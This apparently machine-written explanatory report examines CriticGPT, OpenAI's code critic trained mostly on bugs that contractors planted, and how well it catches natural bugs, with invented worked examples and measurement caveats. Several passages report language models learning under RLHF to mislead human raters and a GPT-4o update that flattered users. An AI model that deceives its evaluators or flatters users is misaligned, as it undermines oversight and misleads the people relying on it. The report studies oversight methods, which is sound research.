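# Code critics trained on human-inserted bugs and how well they catch naturally occurring ones

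## What code critics are and why they are trained on planted bugs

A code critic is a language model that reads a programming question and a program written to answer it, then writes a critique, which is a set of comments that each quote part of the program and describe a fault there. The main example is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI presented in June 2024 and that is now several generations old. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it mostly on programs into which paid contractors had deliberately inserted bugs. They tested it on both planted bugs and natural ones, which ChatGPT had made while trying to write correct code. The method's practical value depends on how well skill at finding planted bugs carries over to natural ones.

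In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI built the predecessor, training models to point out flaws in summaries by imitating critiques that people wrote. McAleese and colleagues kept the basic design but applied it to code, used larger models, and trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

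RLHF is also the method by which OpenAI turned GPT-4 into a chatbot, and its weak spot is the reason OpenAI wanted a critic at all. A freshly pretrained language model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model that received the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006, supplied the right name, and then ran on into scraps of unrelated web text. Developers first train such a model on questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer. Then people compare answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score *r*. In the usual form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

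P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model in this loop learns about quality only from the raters' preferences. If raters approve programs that crash on empty input because they never tried empty input, the reward model learns to score such programs well and the language model learns to write them. RLHF works as well as it does because judging an answer usually takes less effort than producing one. But a better model makes subtler mistakes, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) calls this a fundamental limitation of the method. OpenAI's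 *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had already warned that models may learn to give answers that look good but contain errors people systematically miss.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it on programming problems in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a pilot, their raters mostly checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Student programmers with ten minutes per program then approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 points.

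There is good reason to doubt the set-up behind this finding, which would otherwise be alarming. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported that the training code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and capped the model's programs at 384 tokens (word fragments), which may by itself have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun the programming experiment, but when they reran one of the question-answering experiments with its own faults fixed, the model became more accurate instead of more misleading.

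The three accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and add that it has done so in a production system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, days after release, because the model had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to the passage Willison (2025) quoted from it, one of several changes that may have contributed was an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The incentive is therefore real, but those ratings came from users rather than people paid to rate code, and its strength in ordinary RLHF for programming remains unknown.

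### What the critic is for

A critic is meant to help raters do their job better. Leike (2023), a co-author of both the 2022 and the 2024 work, used code to explain the reasoning in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He said that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but that checking a bug is much easier when someone points to the line and an input that breaks it.

In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's program tested whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT objected that files in a directory with a similar name would also pass the test. A file in "/safedir_old" does pass, because its path also starts with "/safedir". A rater might well miss this problem when reading the code alone, but needs only about a minute to confirm it after reading the comment.

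The hope is that catching more bugs leads to better ratings, which lead to a better reward model and then a better ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues tested the first part of this chain and assumed the rest, because training whole chatbots with and without critic-assisted raters would have cost too much. They noted that the assumption could fail if a critic replaces some human biases with its own, because RLHF amplifies consistent bias in the ratings.

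Code can often be checked by running it instead of asking human raters, and much of today's training does use automatic checks. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a larger process that now also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model earns its reward by, for instance, passing tests. But chatbot requests seldom come with a test suite, and McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for open-ended tasks that have no such check. Code was a suitable place to develop one partly because a claim about a bug is easier to settle than a claim about, say, the quality of an essay.

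### Why plant bugs at all

Raters who cannot tell whether a program is right also have trouble judging critiques of it. This is a problem for training a critic by sampling several critiques of each unmodified ChatGPT answer and asking people which is best. Saunders and colleagues had met the same problem in 2022, when they could not distinguish a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one. They had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-see flaw and record what the flaw was, so that at least one correct critique was known beforehand.

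McAleese and colleagues did the same with code. Contractors inserted a bug into a program written by ChatGPT, which the researchers called tampering, and described the bug in writing. Anyone can check a critique against this description, which serves as the reference bug. The researchers gave four reasons for preferring this method to using only unmodified answers.

A critique can win a comparison by sounding like the work of a careful reviewer. When raters are given a reference bug, they also judge whether the critique mentions that bug, and tone influences this judgment much less. This measure is called critique-bug inclusion (CBI). Style still has some influence on the reward model, because the model learned from the raters' overall rankings and CBI was only one of the things they considered.

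Raters also struggle to judge obscure claims. In one published sample, CriticGPT complained that a program imported an encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. A rater has to know the history of both Python packages to judge that complaint. Someone who planted a bug knows that bug thoroughly and can recognise a correct account of it without research, but every other claim in the critique remains just as hard to verify.

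Omissions are worse because a rater cannot mark a critique down for missing a bug that the rater has not seen either. Planting a bug lets the rater notice if the critique misses that one, but it doesn't help with bugs that were in ChatGPT's program before the contractor edited it. A critique that misses those may still look complete.

Many ordinary answers have no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little about finding one. Having people insert bugs guarantees that each edited program contains a serious one. However, the critic then learns mostly from broken code, unlike the code it would review in use.

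Existing collections of bugs from human software projects would also have supplied known targets. McAleese and colleagues preferred to tamper with ChatGPT's programs because the rest of the code would still be ChatGPT's own. When Leike presented the general idea in 2023, an audience member objected that one might detect traces of the editing instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that planted flaws should resemble natural ones, and said it was an open question how much the difference would matter in practice. McAleese and colleagues later conceded that their planted bugs were quite different from natural ones.

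### Measuring a critic

Recall is the share of bugs that a critic finds. Precision is the share of its claims that are true. The base rate is the share of programs that have a bug. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a critic was trained on and the data it is later used on.

An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose a critic makes at most one claim per program. It correctly reports 80% of the bugs of the kind it trained on and raises a false alarm on 20% of programs without a bug. It reviews 1,000 programs, half of them with planted bugs, and then 1,000 programs from everyday use, of which only 100 have a bug. In the last row, 40 of those 100 bugs are of kinds that nobody thought to plant, and the critic finds 12 of those 40 and 48 of the other 60.

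| 1,000 programs | With a bug | Bugs found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Everyday code, familiar kinds of bug | 100 | 80 | 180 | 80% | 31% |
| Everyday code, some unfamiliar kinds | 100 | 60 | 180 | 60% | 25% |

The critic is equally skilled in the first two rows, but most of its claims are false in the second, solely because there are fewer bugs to find. Recall falls only in the last row. Someone who saw only the 80% in the top row could not predict either effect.

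Every program in the two main test sets for CriticGPT has a known bug. The sets can therefore show whether recall falls when the kind of bug changes, but not the many false alarms that would occur when few programs have bugs. Recall also means something different on each set. Planted bugs are known because somebody inserted them, but natural bugs are counted only if somebody has found them, so recall on natural bugs covers only those that people were able to notice.

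### Four meanings of "does it transfer?"

Here, transfer means that training on planted bugs makes a critic better at catching natural ones. Someone who asks whether CriticGPT's skill transfers could be asking any of four questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

The most modest question is whether the trained critic handles natural bugs better than a model without the special training. The obvious comparison is with ChatGPT prompted to write critiques, but it needs care because the production version of ChatGPT was trained with more data and computing power than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues therefore also trained a version of ChatGPT on a smaller budget as a closer match.

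A critic can pass that test even if most of its gain on planted bugs doesn't carry over to natural ones. If training raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% on planted bugs and from 60% to 65% on natural ones, the critic has improved on natural bugs, but only a quarter as much. Detecting this loss requires results for both models on both kinds of bug, preferably using the same measure. In their analysis of generalisation, McAleese and colleagues compare CBI on planted bugs with comprehensiveness on natural ones, meaning whether the rater thinks a critique includes every clear and severe problem. A gap between those two figures is hard to interpret because they measure different things.

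Someone deciding how to spend a training budget will care more about whether critics learn better from planted bugs than from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues trained critics without any tampered programs, using GPT-4 instead of people to do the scoring, but those critics learned from unmodified answers with no reference bug attached. Three of the four reasons for tampering concern the lack of a reference bug, and a natural bug that somebody has found and described could serve as one just as well. The fairest test would compare training on planted bugs with training on documented natural bugs, which this experiment did not do.

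A critic would be most useful for catching bugs that human raters miss, because those are the errors that cause harm in RLHF. A test set of natural bugs that raters had already pointed out cannot measure how well it does this. Testing it requires running the critic on answers that raters had marked as flawless and having people check the bugs it reports. This shows how many of the reported bugs are real, but it cannot measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the answers contain.

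## How the bugs were planted and the critic trained

### From a ChatGPT answer to a tampered program

Almost all the programs came from the questions and answers that OpenAI already used to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues kept an answer if at least half of its lines were Python. They extracted the largest block of code and discarded the text around it, so the critic received only the user's question and the program.

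The programs that contractors edited were short. They averaged 396 tokens (a few dozen lines), and only one in twenty was longer than 660. The researchers did not attempt projects with several files.

The contractors came from the pool of people who rated ChatGPT's answers, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. After inserting a subtle bug into a program, a contractor described it as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. Contractors could insert more than one bug in a program, and they described each one separately. Together, these descriptions formed what McAleese and colleagues call the gold critique, which was later compared with the models' critiques.

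### A planted bug in one line

In the example that McAleese and colleagues use to illustrate the process, a user wants a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's program is correct:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the second line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The original line creates a new empty list n times. The edited line creates one empty list and repeats a reference to it n times, so every element of the outer list is the same inner list. Python is designed to work this way. D'Aprano (2021), in *Shallow copy occurs when list multiplication is used to create nested lists*, closed a report that called the behaviour a bug in Python, explaining that multiplying a list repeats references to its items rather than copying them.

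If n is 3, both versions return something that prints as three empty lists, so a test that only compares the printed result passes. But suppose a shop's program uses the function to make a list of orders for each of three customers, then adds "tea" to the first customer's list. ChatGPT's version adds tea to that customer's orders only, while the edited version adds it to all three customers' orders, because they share a single list. If the program instead replaced the first customer's list with a new one, the other two would stay empty and the bug would remain hidden.

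The contractor explains in the bug description that the line creates several references to the same list, so a change to one list changes them all. A critique that quotes the edited line and explains this counts as a catch. Another critique in the same illustration is that the name "n_lists" is not very descriptive, which may be true but does not count as a catch. A critique that quotes the right line but wrongly claims that Python cannot multiply a list by a number should not count either, because the contractor has to judge whether the critique pointed out the particular problem in the description. Contractors rated this from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included), with 4 for unsure, so a vague warning that the line "may behave unexpectedly" could score near the middle.

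This bug is probably easier to catch than most that the contractors planted. An old edition of the official Python documentation explains nearly the same code, with the comment that the behaviour "often haunts new Python programmers", so a model trained on large amounts of text about programming has very likely encountered it before.

### Making the bugs hard to catch

To get harder bugs, McAleese and colleagues had contractors test their edits on a critic, a method they call adversarial collection. The critic was supposed to miss the bug in at least one of three critiques, which could differ because a language model's output is partly random. If it caught the bug in all three, the contractor was supposed to plant a trickier one. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder to find, both for critics and for the research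 team.

The rule is milder than it may sound. Suppose a critic has a chance p of catching a particular bug each time it writes a critique, and the three attempts are independent. The bug then passes the check with probability

1 − p³

A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of passing the check. The chance falls to 49% for a bug it catches 80% of the time and to 14% for one it catches 95% of the time. The check therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic finds nearly every time.

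The mildness of this check is useful for training, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. A critic that never mentions shared lists, for example, earns no reward for mentioning them. The critic can learn from bugs that it catches on some attempts and misses on others, and a much stricter check would have removed many of them.

During the project, the researchers twice replaced the critic that contractors used for testing, so contractors worked against better critics over time. They tested much of the training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT.

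This selection also affects the test results. The test set of planted bugs, Human Inserted Bugs, is a part of the same collection held back from training, so it contains bugs that contractors submitted partly because ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT had missed them. A model will tend to do worse on bugs chosen because it missed them than on unfiltered bugs. McAleese and colleagues do not divide the test results by which critic the contractors had used, so it is hard to know whether the selection made ChatGPT or CriticGPT look worse, or by how much. The natural bugs did not go through this check, which is another reason to be careful when comparing catch rates on planted and natural bugs.

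### Ranking the critiques

Once the edited program was ready, the same contractor compared four critiques of it, three from models and the gold critique. Besides judging whether each one included the reference bug, the contractor rated on the same seven-point scale whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem" (the form's term for a hallucinated bug), and how concise it was. Finally, the contractor rated how good each critique was relative to the other three. The instructions were to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

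Contractors also explained their ratings in writing. More experienced reviewers checked a random selection of tasks, covering 14% of the median contractor's work.

Contractors ranked their own critiques against others, which could bias them towards their own work. When different contractors re-rated the gold critiques, they typically gave lower scores than the writers had. Contractors did occasionally rate a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own, but the bias may still have influenced what the critic learned. Human critiques in the training data averaged 126 tokens, against 310 for model critiques of tampered programs. If contractors ranked their own short critiques too highly, and those critiques dealt only with the planted bug, a reward model could learn to prefer short critiques about one serious problem and undervalue critiques that mention several. McAleese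 and colleagues did not test for this effect, which would be difficult to separate from the effect of their explicit instruction to favour concise critiques.

Contractors also ranked critiques of unmodified ChatGPT programs, which had no reference bug. They agreed with one another less often on these, so the rankings gave the reward model a less consistent signal.

### From rankings to a trained critic

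The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. A ranking of four critiques contains six pairs, each showing which critique the contractor preferred. In the n_lists example, suppose the reward model scores the critique about shared lists at 3 and the one about the function's name at 1. By the usual formula, it predicts that a contractor would prefer the first 88% of the time. If contractors disagree with such predictions, training changes the scores.

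McAleese and colleagues do not describe giving the reward model the contractor's description of the bug. It presumably had to work without one, because they also used it to score critiques when the critic was in use, and there is normally no description then. If so, the reward model has to determine from the program itself whether the inner lists really are shared. The contractor knows the answer for certain, but the critic receives only the reward model's estimate of what the contractor would prefer, and a reward model that is wrong about some detail of Python could reward a false claim made confidently.

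The researchers trained the reward model on all their critique comparisons plus as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as their computing budget allowed, and they chose the mixture that predicted best on held-back critique data. The reward model was therefore also trained on people's preferences between ordinary chatbot answers, which had nothing to do with planted bugs.

The critic then went through the usual last step of RLHF, writing new critiques of programs from the reward model's training data. It was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a model changes at each update. Contractors no longer took part, so the critic could write many critiques of the same program without anyone having to read them.

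In the n_lists example, training is meant to make the critic more likely to explain the shared list than to complain about the name, because critiques that explain the list earn higher scores. For this to help with other programs, PPO has to strengthen something more general than a remark about one line, such as a habit of working out which objects a program shares. The scores alone cannot guarantee that, because they can just as well strengthen a habit of looking for the sorts of mistakes that contractors tend to plant.

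CriticGPT, the versions of ChatGPT it was compared with, and their reward models all started from the same saved model. The critic and the ChatGPT versions also received the same prompt asking for a critique. The researchers had adjusted that prompt by hand to make ChatGPT follow the required format as often as possible. The models therefore differ in their training after the shared starting point, not in how carefully they were prompted.

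The model trained with PPO is called CriticGPT (RL only). The full CriticGPT adds Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), a search step that lengthens and selects critiques at inference time without changing the trained model.

### How much of the training data was tampered with?

McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of their training data came from tampering and that they also included some unmodified data. This is hard to reconcile with a table in their appendix that lists the total and average number of tokens for each kind of text. The counts below are this report's rough estimates, made by dividing the total by the average. The average lengths are the published figures, rounded.

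| | Tampered | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Programs (calculated) | about 7,300 | about 5,700 |
| Model critiques (calculated) | about 21,900 | about 23,100 |
| Human critiques (calculated) | about 7,300 | none listed |
| Average question, in tokens | 110 | 92 |
| Average program, in tokens | 396 | 313 |
| Average model critique, in tokens | 310 | 226 |

On these figures, about 56% of all programs are tampered programs, and slightly under half of the model critiques are about them.

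The counts fit the way the contractors worked. Each tampered program has three model critiques and one human critique, and each unmodified program has four model critiques, so every program has the four critiques that a contractor would compare at once. That makes a simple misprint unlikely. But McAleese and colleagues do not explain how they counted the data in the table. They may have included comparisons that they collected and hardly used, or trained more often on the tampered examples than on the others. Either is possible, because they merged data from several months of work with many models of different sizes. They did not release the dataset, because it came from data used to train the production version of ChatGPT, so outsiders cannot check.

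The discrepancy matters for transfer because, if roughly 5,700 of the programs were just as ChatGPT had written them, the critic had a good deal of practice on code with natural bugs or no serious bug at all. Its skill at catching natural bugs could come partly from that practice as well as from the planted bugs. The unmodified programs were evidently not enough on their own, since critics trained without tampered data did much worse in the researchers' automated tests, but they may still have helped when combined with the tampered ones.

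The average lengths also suggest that the two groups differed in more than tampering. Tampered programs were about 26% longer, but a small edit like the one to n_lists adds hardly any text. Their questions were also about 19% longer, even though the contractors' job was to edit the answers. Most likely, the tampered programs came from somewhat longer tasks, either because contractors preferred those or because the researchers selected them differently. A critic trained on both groups could therefore learn that longer programs are more likely to contain a serious bug, which would do little to help it find the bug.

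### Checking for traces of the edit

The objection Leike heard in 2023, that a model might detect signs of editing instead of the flaw, applies directly to this method. A contractor who changes the line in n_lists might not update a comment above it that describes "n independent lists", or might write in a style that ChatGPT never uses. A critic could learn to look for such mismatches, which would help much less on unedited code.

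To look for easy giveaways, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call discriminators, to predict whether a program had been tampered with. The classifiers were language models of several sizes, trained on pairs of good and bad code. Each classifier estimated the probability that a program was good, and its training penalty was the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The researchers also added a large amount of good and bad code from other sources, choosing the mixture that worked best for detecting tampering.

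Small classifiers still struggled with the task, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. If contractors had regularly left crude traces, such as odd spacing or a telltale phrase, a small model should have been able to detect them. The result is therefore decent evidence against crude traces. It is weaker evidence against subtle ones, because a large classifier might do better by understanding the program or by detecting fainter signs of editing, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between the two.

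McAleese and colleagues also compared the critics with the classifiers. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, even though whatever clues the classifier relied on had failed. More generally, the classifiers' scores were a poor predictor of how well critics performed.

The researchers also made this comparison because Saunders and colleagues had proposed measuring the gap between a model's ability to recognize a poor answer and its ability to explain why it is poor. A classifier was supposed to measure the first ability, so that the gap would show how much the critiques leave out. But the critics often succeeded where the classifier failed, so McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier does not bring out all of a model's ability to recognize poor answers. They left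 measuring the gap for later work.

The 54% is also evidence that critics do more than detect edits, since noticing that someone changed a line is not enough to explain that all the inner lists are the same list. Traces of an edit could still show a critic where to look, and that help would disappear on natural bugs. One way to test this would be to have contractors make harmless edits to correct programs and see whether the critic complains about the edited lines more than the rest. McAleese and colleagues report no such test.

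## How naturally occurring bugs were identified

Naturally occurring bugs have no traces of an edit, but someone has to find them before they can be used as a test. McAleese and colleagues looked for them in records from ChatGPT's training, in which raters had scored answers and sometimes explained what was wrong with them. The researchers picked programming answers that the original rater had scored low while pointing out a clear issue. They called this test set Human Detected Bugs.

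The rater's explanation served as the reference bug, just as the contractor's description did for a planted bug. Contractors who later compared critiques of the program saw this explanation and judged whether each critique mentioned the same problem.

The researchers restricted Human Detected Bugs to answers whose raters had written high-quality descriptions of the bug. They had good reason not to rely on a low score alone, because contractors who compared two critiques of an arbitrary low-scored answer often disagreed about which was better.

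A natural bug was therefore identified only if a rater noticed it, considered it bad enough for a low score, and described it well. A rater could miss the bug in the earlier "/safedir" program, for example. If they try the program on a file in an unrelated directory, it correctly refuses, and they may give it a high score. But a rater will almost certainly complain about a program that crashes on its first run.

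Requiring a good description probably favours bugs confined to one place, because those are easier to explain. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can be spread across many lines and hard to locate or explain, and that they did not investigate such cases.

The rater's description covers only what the rater noticed, and a rater who has found one serious problem has little reason to keep looking. A critique that reports a different real bug in the same program gets no credit for including the reference bug.

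### How the two test sets differ

McAleese and colleagues compared the detected bugs with the planted ones using contractors' critiques. The contractors could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about fifty minutes per program. Their critiques were comprehensive more often on the detected bugs, so those bugs were easier for people to catch. The detected bugs were also less severe on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

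Comprehensiveness measures difficulty only indirectly. Planting a bug adds a problem to a program that may already have had others, so part of the gap could arise because the edited programs had more bugs to find. The severity ratings seem to cover only bugs that a comprehensive critique caught, which would leave out the best-hidden bugs in both sets. Still, it would be surprising if the detected bugs were harder to find than the planted ones, because contractors had worked to hide the planted bugs, while every detected bug had already been obvious enough for one person to catch.

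This difference in difficulty makes catch rates for natural and planted bugs harder to compare directly. A critic could catch a larger share of the natural bugs merely because the ones in the test are easier. Comparing several critics on the same set of bugs avoids this problem.

McAleese and colleagues call the planted bugs "quite different" from the mistakes models make on their own, but they published comparisons of only difficulty and severity. They do not report which kinds of natural bug the contractors rarely planted, which is the information most relevant to whether training on planted bugs transfers to natural ones.

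### The effect of counting only noticed bugs

Human Detected Bugs contains only the natural bugs that a rater noticed, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose ChatGPT's programs contain 100 bugs, 60 easy and 40 hard. The first rater finds 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, so 54 easy bugs and 4 hard ones enter the test set. A critic catches 80% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones, whether or not the first rater found them. The last column adds a second rater who is as good as the first.

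| Invented example | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Critic catches | Second rater catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 60 | 40 | 60% | 58% |
| Bugs the first rater found | 54 | 4 | 77% | 84% |
| Bugs the first rater missed | 6 | 36 | 37% | 21% |

The critic scores 77% on the detected bugs but would score only 60% on the whole collection. Hard bugs make up 40% of the collection but only about 7% of the detected set, so the test mostly measures how the critic handles easy bugs. Its catch rate is lowest on the bugs that the first rater missed.

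Keeping only the bugs the first rater caught raises the second rater's catch rate even more than the critic's, because the two raters tend to notice the same things. The second rater therefore appears better than the critic on the detected set, although the critic catches slightly more of all the bugs. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues came from the same pool as ChatGPT's raters, so results on Human Detected Bugs may overstate how well people do compared with a critic.

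Human Detected Bugs can also understate a critic's improvement. Suppose better training doubles the critic's catch rate on hard bugs, from 30% to 60%. Its catch rate on all bugs rises from 60% to 72%, but its score on that set rises only from 77% to 79%. Training on deliberately difficult planted bugs could plausibly produce such an improvement.

In general, let h be the first rater's chance of finding a particular bug and c the critic's chance of catching it. If, for any given bug, the critic's success does not depend on whether the rater found it, then

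catch rate on detected bugs − catch rate on all bugs = Cov(h, c) / mean(h)

The covariance, Cov(h, c), is positive when the critic does better on bugs that people find easily. In the example it is 0.096, and dividing it by the mean of h, 0.58, gives the gap of about 17 percentage points. There would be no gap if the critic caught easy and hard bugs equally often. If it did best on the bugs people miss, it would score lower on the detected set than on all bugs.

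That last possibility is realistic for some bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors sometimes didn't know a particular Python library well enough to review the code, and a language model may have learned that library well.

### Other ways to find natural bugs

Tests can find a bug without anyone having to notice it in the code. The current version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) covers 126 studies up to June 2026. Of the studies that named their method, 39% used dynamic analysis, which means running the code. About 35% used tools that analyse code without running it, and 28% relied on people reading it.

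*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) studied programs that had crashed or returned the wrong output in a test. One task was to list a program's command-line flags in a single line of text. OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, wrote a function that looks reasonable but also sorts the flags alphabetically, which was not part of the task. A test that compares the output with the expected text catches this bug, but a human rater might easily miss it.

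Tests can also be too strict. In another task, Codex had to write a function that checks whether an address refers to the local computer. Its version recognised three standard names for the local computer, but the reference solution also accepted the computer's own network name. Tambon and colleagues classed the omission as a bug. The request did not mention network names, so a rater who read only the request could reasonably have accepted the program.

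The more common worry is that tests miss bugs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the relevant code from tests that run it but accept behaviour that only looks correct. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in real Python projects, and found 36 problems with insufficient tests. Of the models' fixes that passed the original tests on those problems, 28.4% were wrong in one version of the benchmark and 15.7% in another. These figures cover only problems with weak tests, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is lower. They still show that a set of bugs built from failing tests also leaves some bugs out.

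Researchers can also find bugs by working backwards from bug-fix commits, the recorded changes that repaired them. This method misses bugs that nobody has repaired and labels much harmless code as faulty. Herbold and colleagues (2020) estimated in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* that only 17% to 32% of the changes in such commits fix the underlying problem. To get cleaner examples, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced each known defect to the one pull request (a proposed set of changes) that had introduced it. They kept only defects that a reviewer could have detected from that request. This makes the test fairer to reviewers but also leaves out some real bugs.

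Code review comments are another source. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) judges AI reviewers against comments that engineers wrote on 350 pull requests. Such comments record only what a colleague noticed, so, like Human Detected Bugs, they omit bugs that people missed. Most of them also do not concern bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a potential defect. *AACR-Bench* (2026) tries to fill the gaps by adding comments that models wrote and human experts verified. This can add bugs that the original reviewers missed, provided that a model found them and the experts could recognise them.

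Keeping only the comments that developers acted on would miss valid bug reports, perhaps especially those from AI reviewers, because developers ignore many valid comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) used language models to judge 5,652 comments and classed 3,955 as valid. By this automated count, developers addressed 60% of human reviewers' comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI tools, depending on the tool.

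A developer acting on a review comment is also weak evidence that the comment was right. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that the developer may change the relevant line for an unrelated reason. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes fixing the problem from applying a suggested edit or closing the discussion.

An advantage of Human Detected Bugs over these methods is that a person described each bug in words, so it is fairly easy to check whether a critique found the same bug. A failing test shows that something is wrong but may not show where, so someone would still have to diagnose the bug before using it to judge critiques.

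### Different models make different bugs

Even a perfect method of finding bugs would only show the kinds of bugs made by the model that wrote the programs. Gao and colleagues conclude that different models, and even different sizes of the same model, tend to produce different types of bugs on the same task. They also warn that researchers have studied some models far more than others. GPT models appear in 108 of the 126 studies they reviewed, so part of the apparent variety in GPT's bugs may reflect how often researchers have studied those models.

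Studies that give several models the same tasks largely avoid this problem. In the sample that Tambon and colleagues examined, missed corner cases (unusual inputs that a program fails to handle) made up 23.5% of the bug labels for Codex but only 5.6% for CodeGen, a weaker model that more often misread the task. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger contrast on 600 programming problems. StarCoder-2 wrote programs that took the wrong number or type of inputs on 37.7% of the problems, compared with 0.7% for DeepSeekCoder. Both were open models for writing code, released within about a month of each other.

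Bug severity also varies by model. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) rated about 14% of the bugs from Claude Sonnet 4 and from Llama 3.2 90B as "blockers", which can stop an application from working, compared with about 7% of those from GPT-4o.

Human Detected Bugs is therefore one sample of natural bugs, taken from short Python programs that ChatGPT wrote in or before 2024. Such a sample may also be less representative for newer models. Gao and colleagues observe, with the same warning about uneven research, that simple bugs became less common as GPT models improved, while logic errors became more prominent. If raters find those errors harder to notice, the selection effect grows. Suppose a newer model in the invented example makes 20 easy bugs and 80 hard ones, and the first rater and critic are unchanged. The critic would then catch 65% of the detected bugs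 but only 40% of all the bugs.

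## Catch rates on planted and natural bugs

Contractors judged critiques of planted and natural bugs on the same form, but McAleese and colleagues did not publish the same results for both. Their main measure for planted bugs is critique-bug inclusion (CBI), their closest measure to a catch rate. For both planted and natural bugs, they report comprehensiveness, the share of critiques that missed no serious problem, and preference, how often contractors rated one critic's critique above another's overall.

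The best-known figure about CriticGPT, 63%, is a preference rate on natural bugs. Readers can easily mistake it for a catch rate, partly because the same sentence of the paper's abstract also includes the claim that models catch more bugs than contractors paid for code review. The paper's chart of bugs caught covers only planted bugs. Contractors also answered the CBI question for natural bugs, but the researchers published no catch rates from those answers.

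OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, meaning that another contractor preferred the assisted critique in about 60% of comparisons. The news article *OpenAI introduces CriticGPT, an AI tool that helps coders identify bugs* (D'Cruze, 2024) misreported this as a 60% improvement in code review outcomes. Two equally good critiques would each be preferred half the time, so the assisted critiques' advantage was about ten percentage points above chance.

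### How the measures differ

A critique of the n_lists program that explains the shared list but misses a crash elsewhere in the code would count as a catch under CBI, but it would not be comprehensive. On natural bugs, raters had a description of the known bug, so they should rarely have called a critique comprehensive if it missed that bug, unless they thought the bug too minor to matter. The comprehensiveness rate is therefore probably a rough lower bound on the unpublished catch rate.

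When several contractors rated the same critiques of planted bugs, they agreed considerably less about whether a critique was comprehensive than about whether it included the reference bug, so comprehensiveness is the noisier measure.

Preference rates measure bug catching even less directly, because raters also reward concise writing and penalise false or trivial complaints. Suppose two critics, A and B, each catch 80% of bugs, independently of each other. On 16% of programs only A catches the bug, on another 16% only B does, and the rater always prefers the critique that caught it. On the remaining 68%, the rater prefers A 70% of the time because its critiques are tidier. A then wins 64% of all comparisons without catching any more bugs than B.

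Something like this probably explains part of CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT on natural bugs. OpenAI attributes the lead partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

### The human baseline

The people in these comparisons came from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and typically took about fifty minutes per program. Raters did not know who or what had written each critique, and nobody rated their own critiques in the tests.

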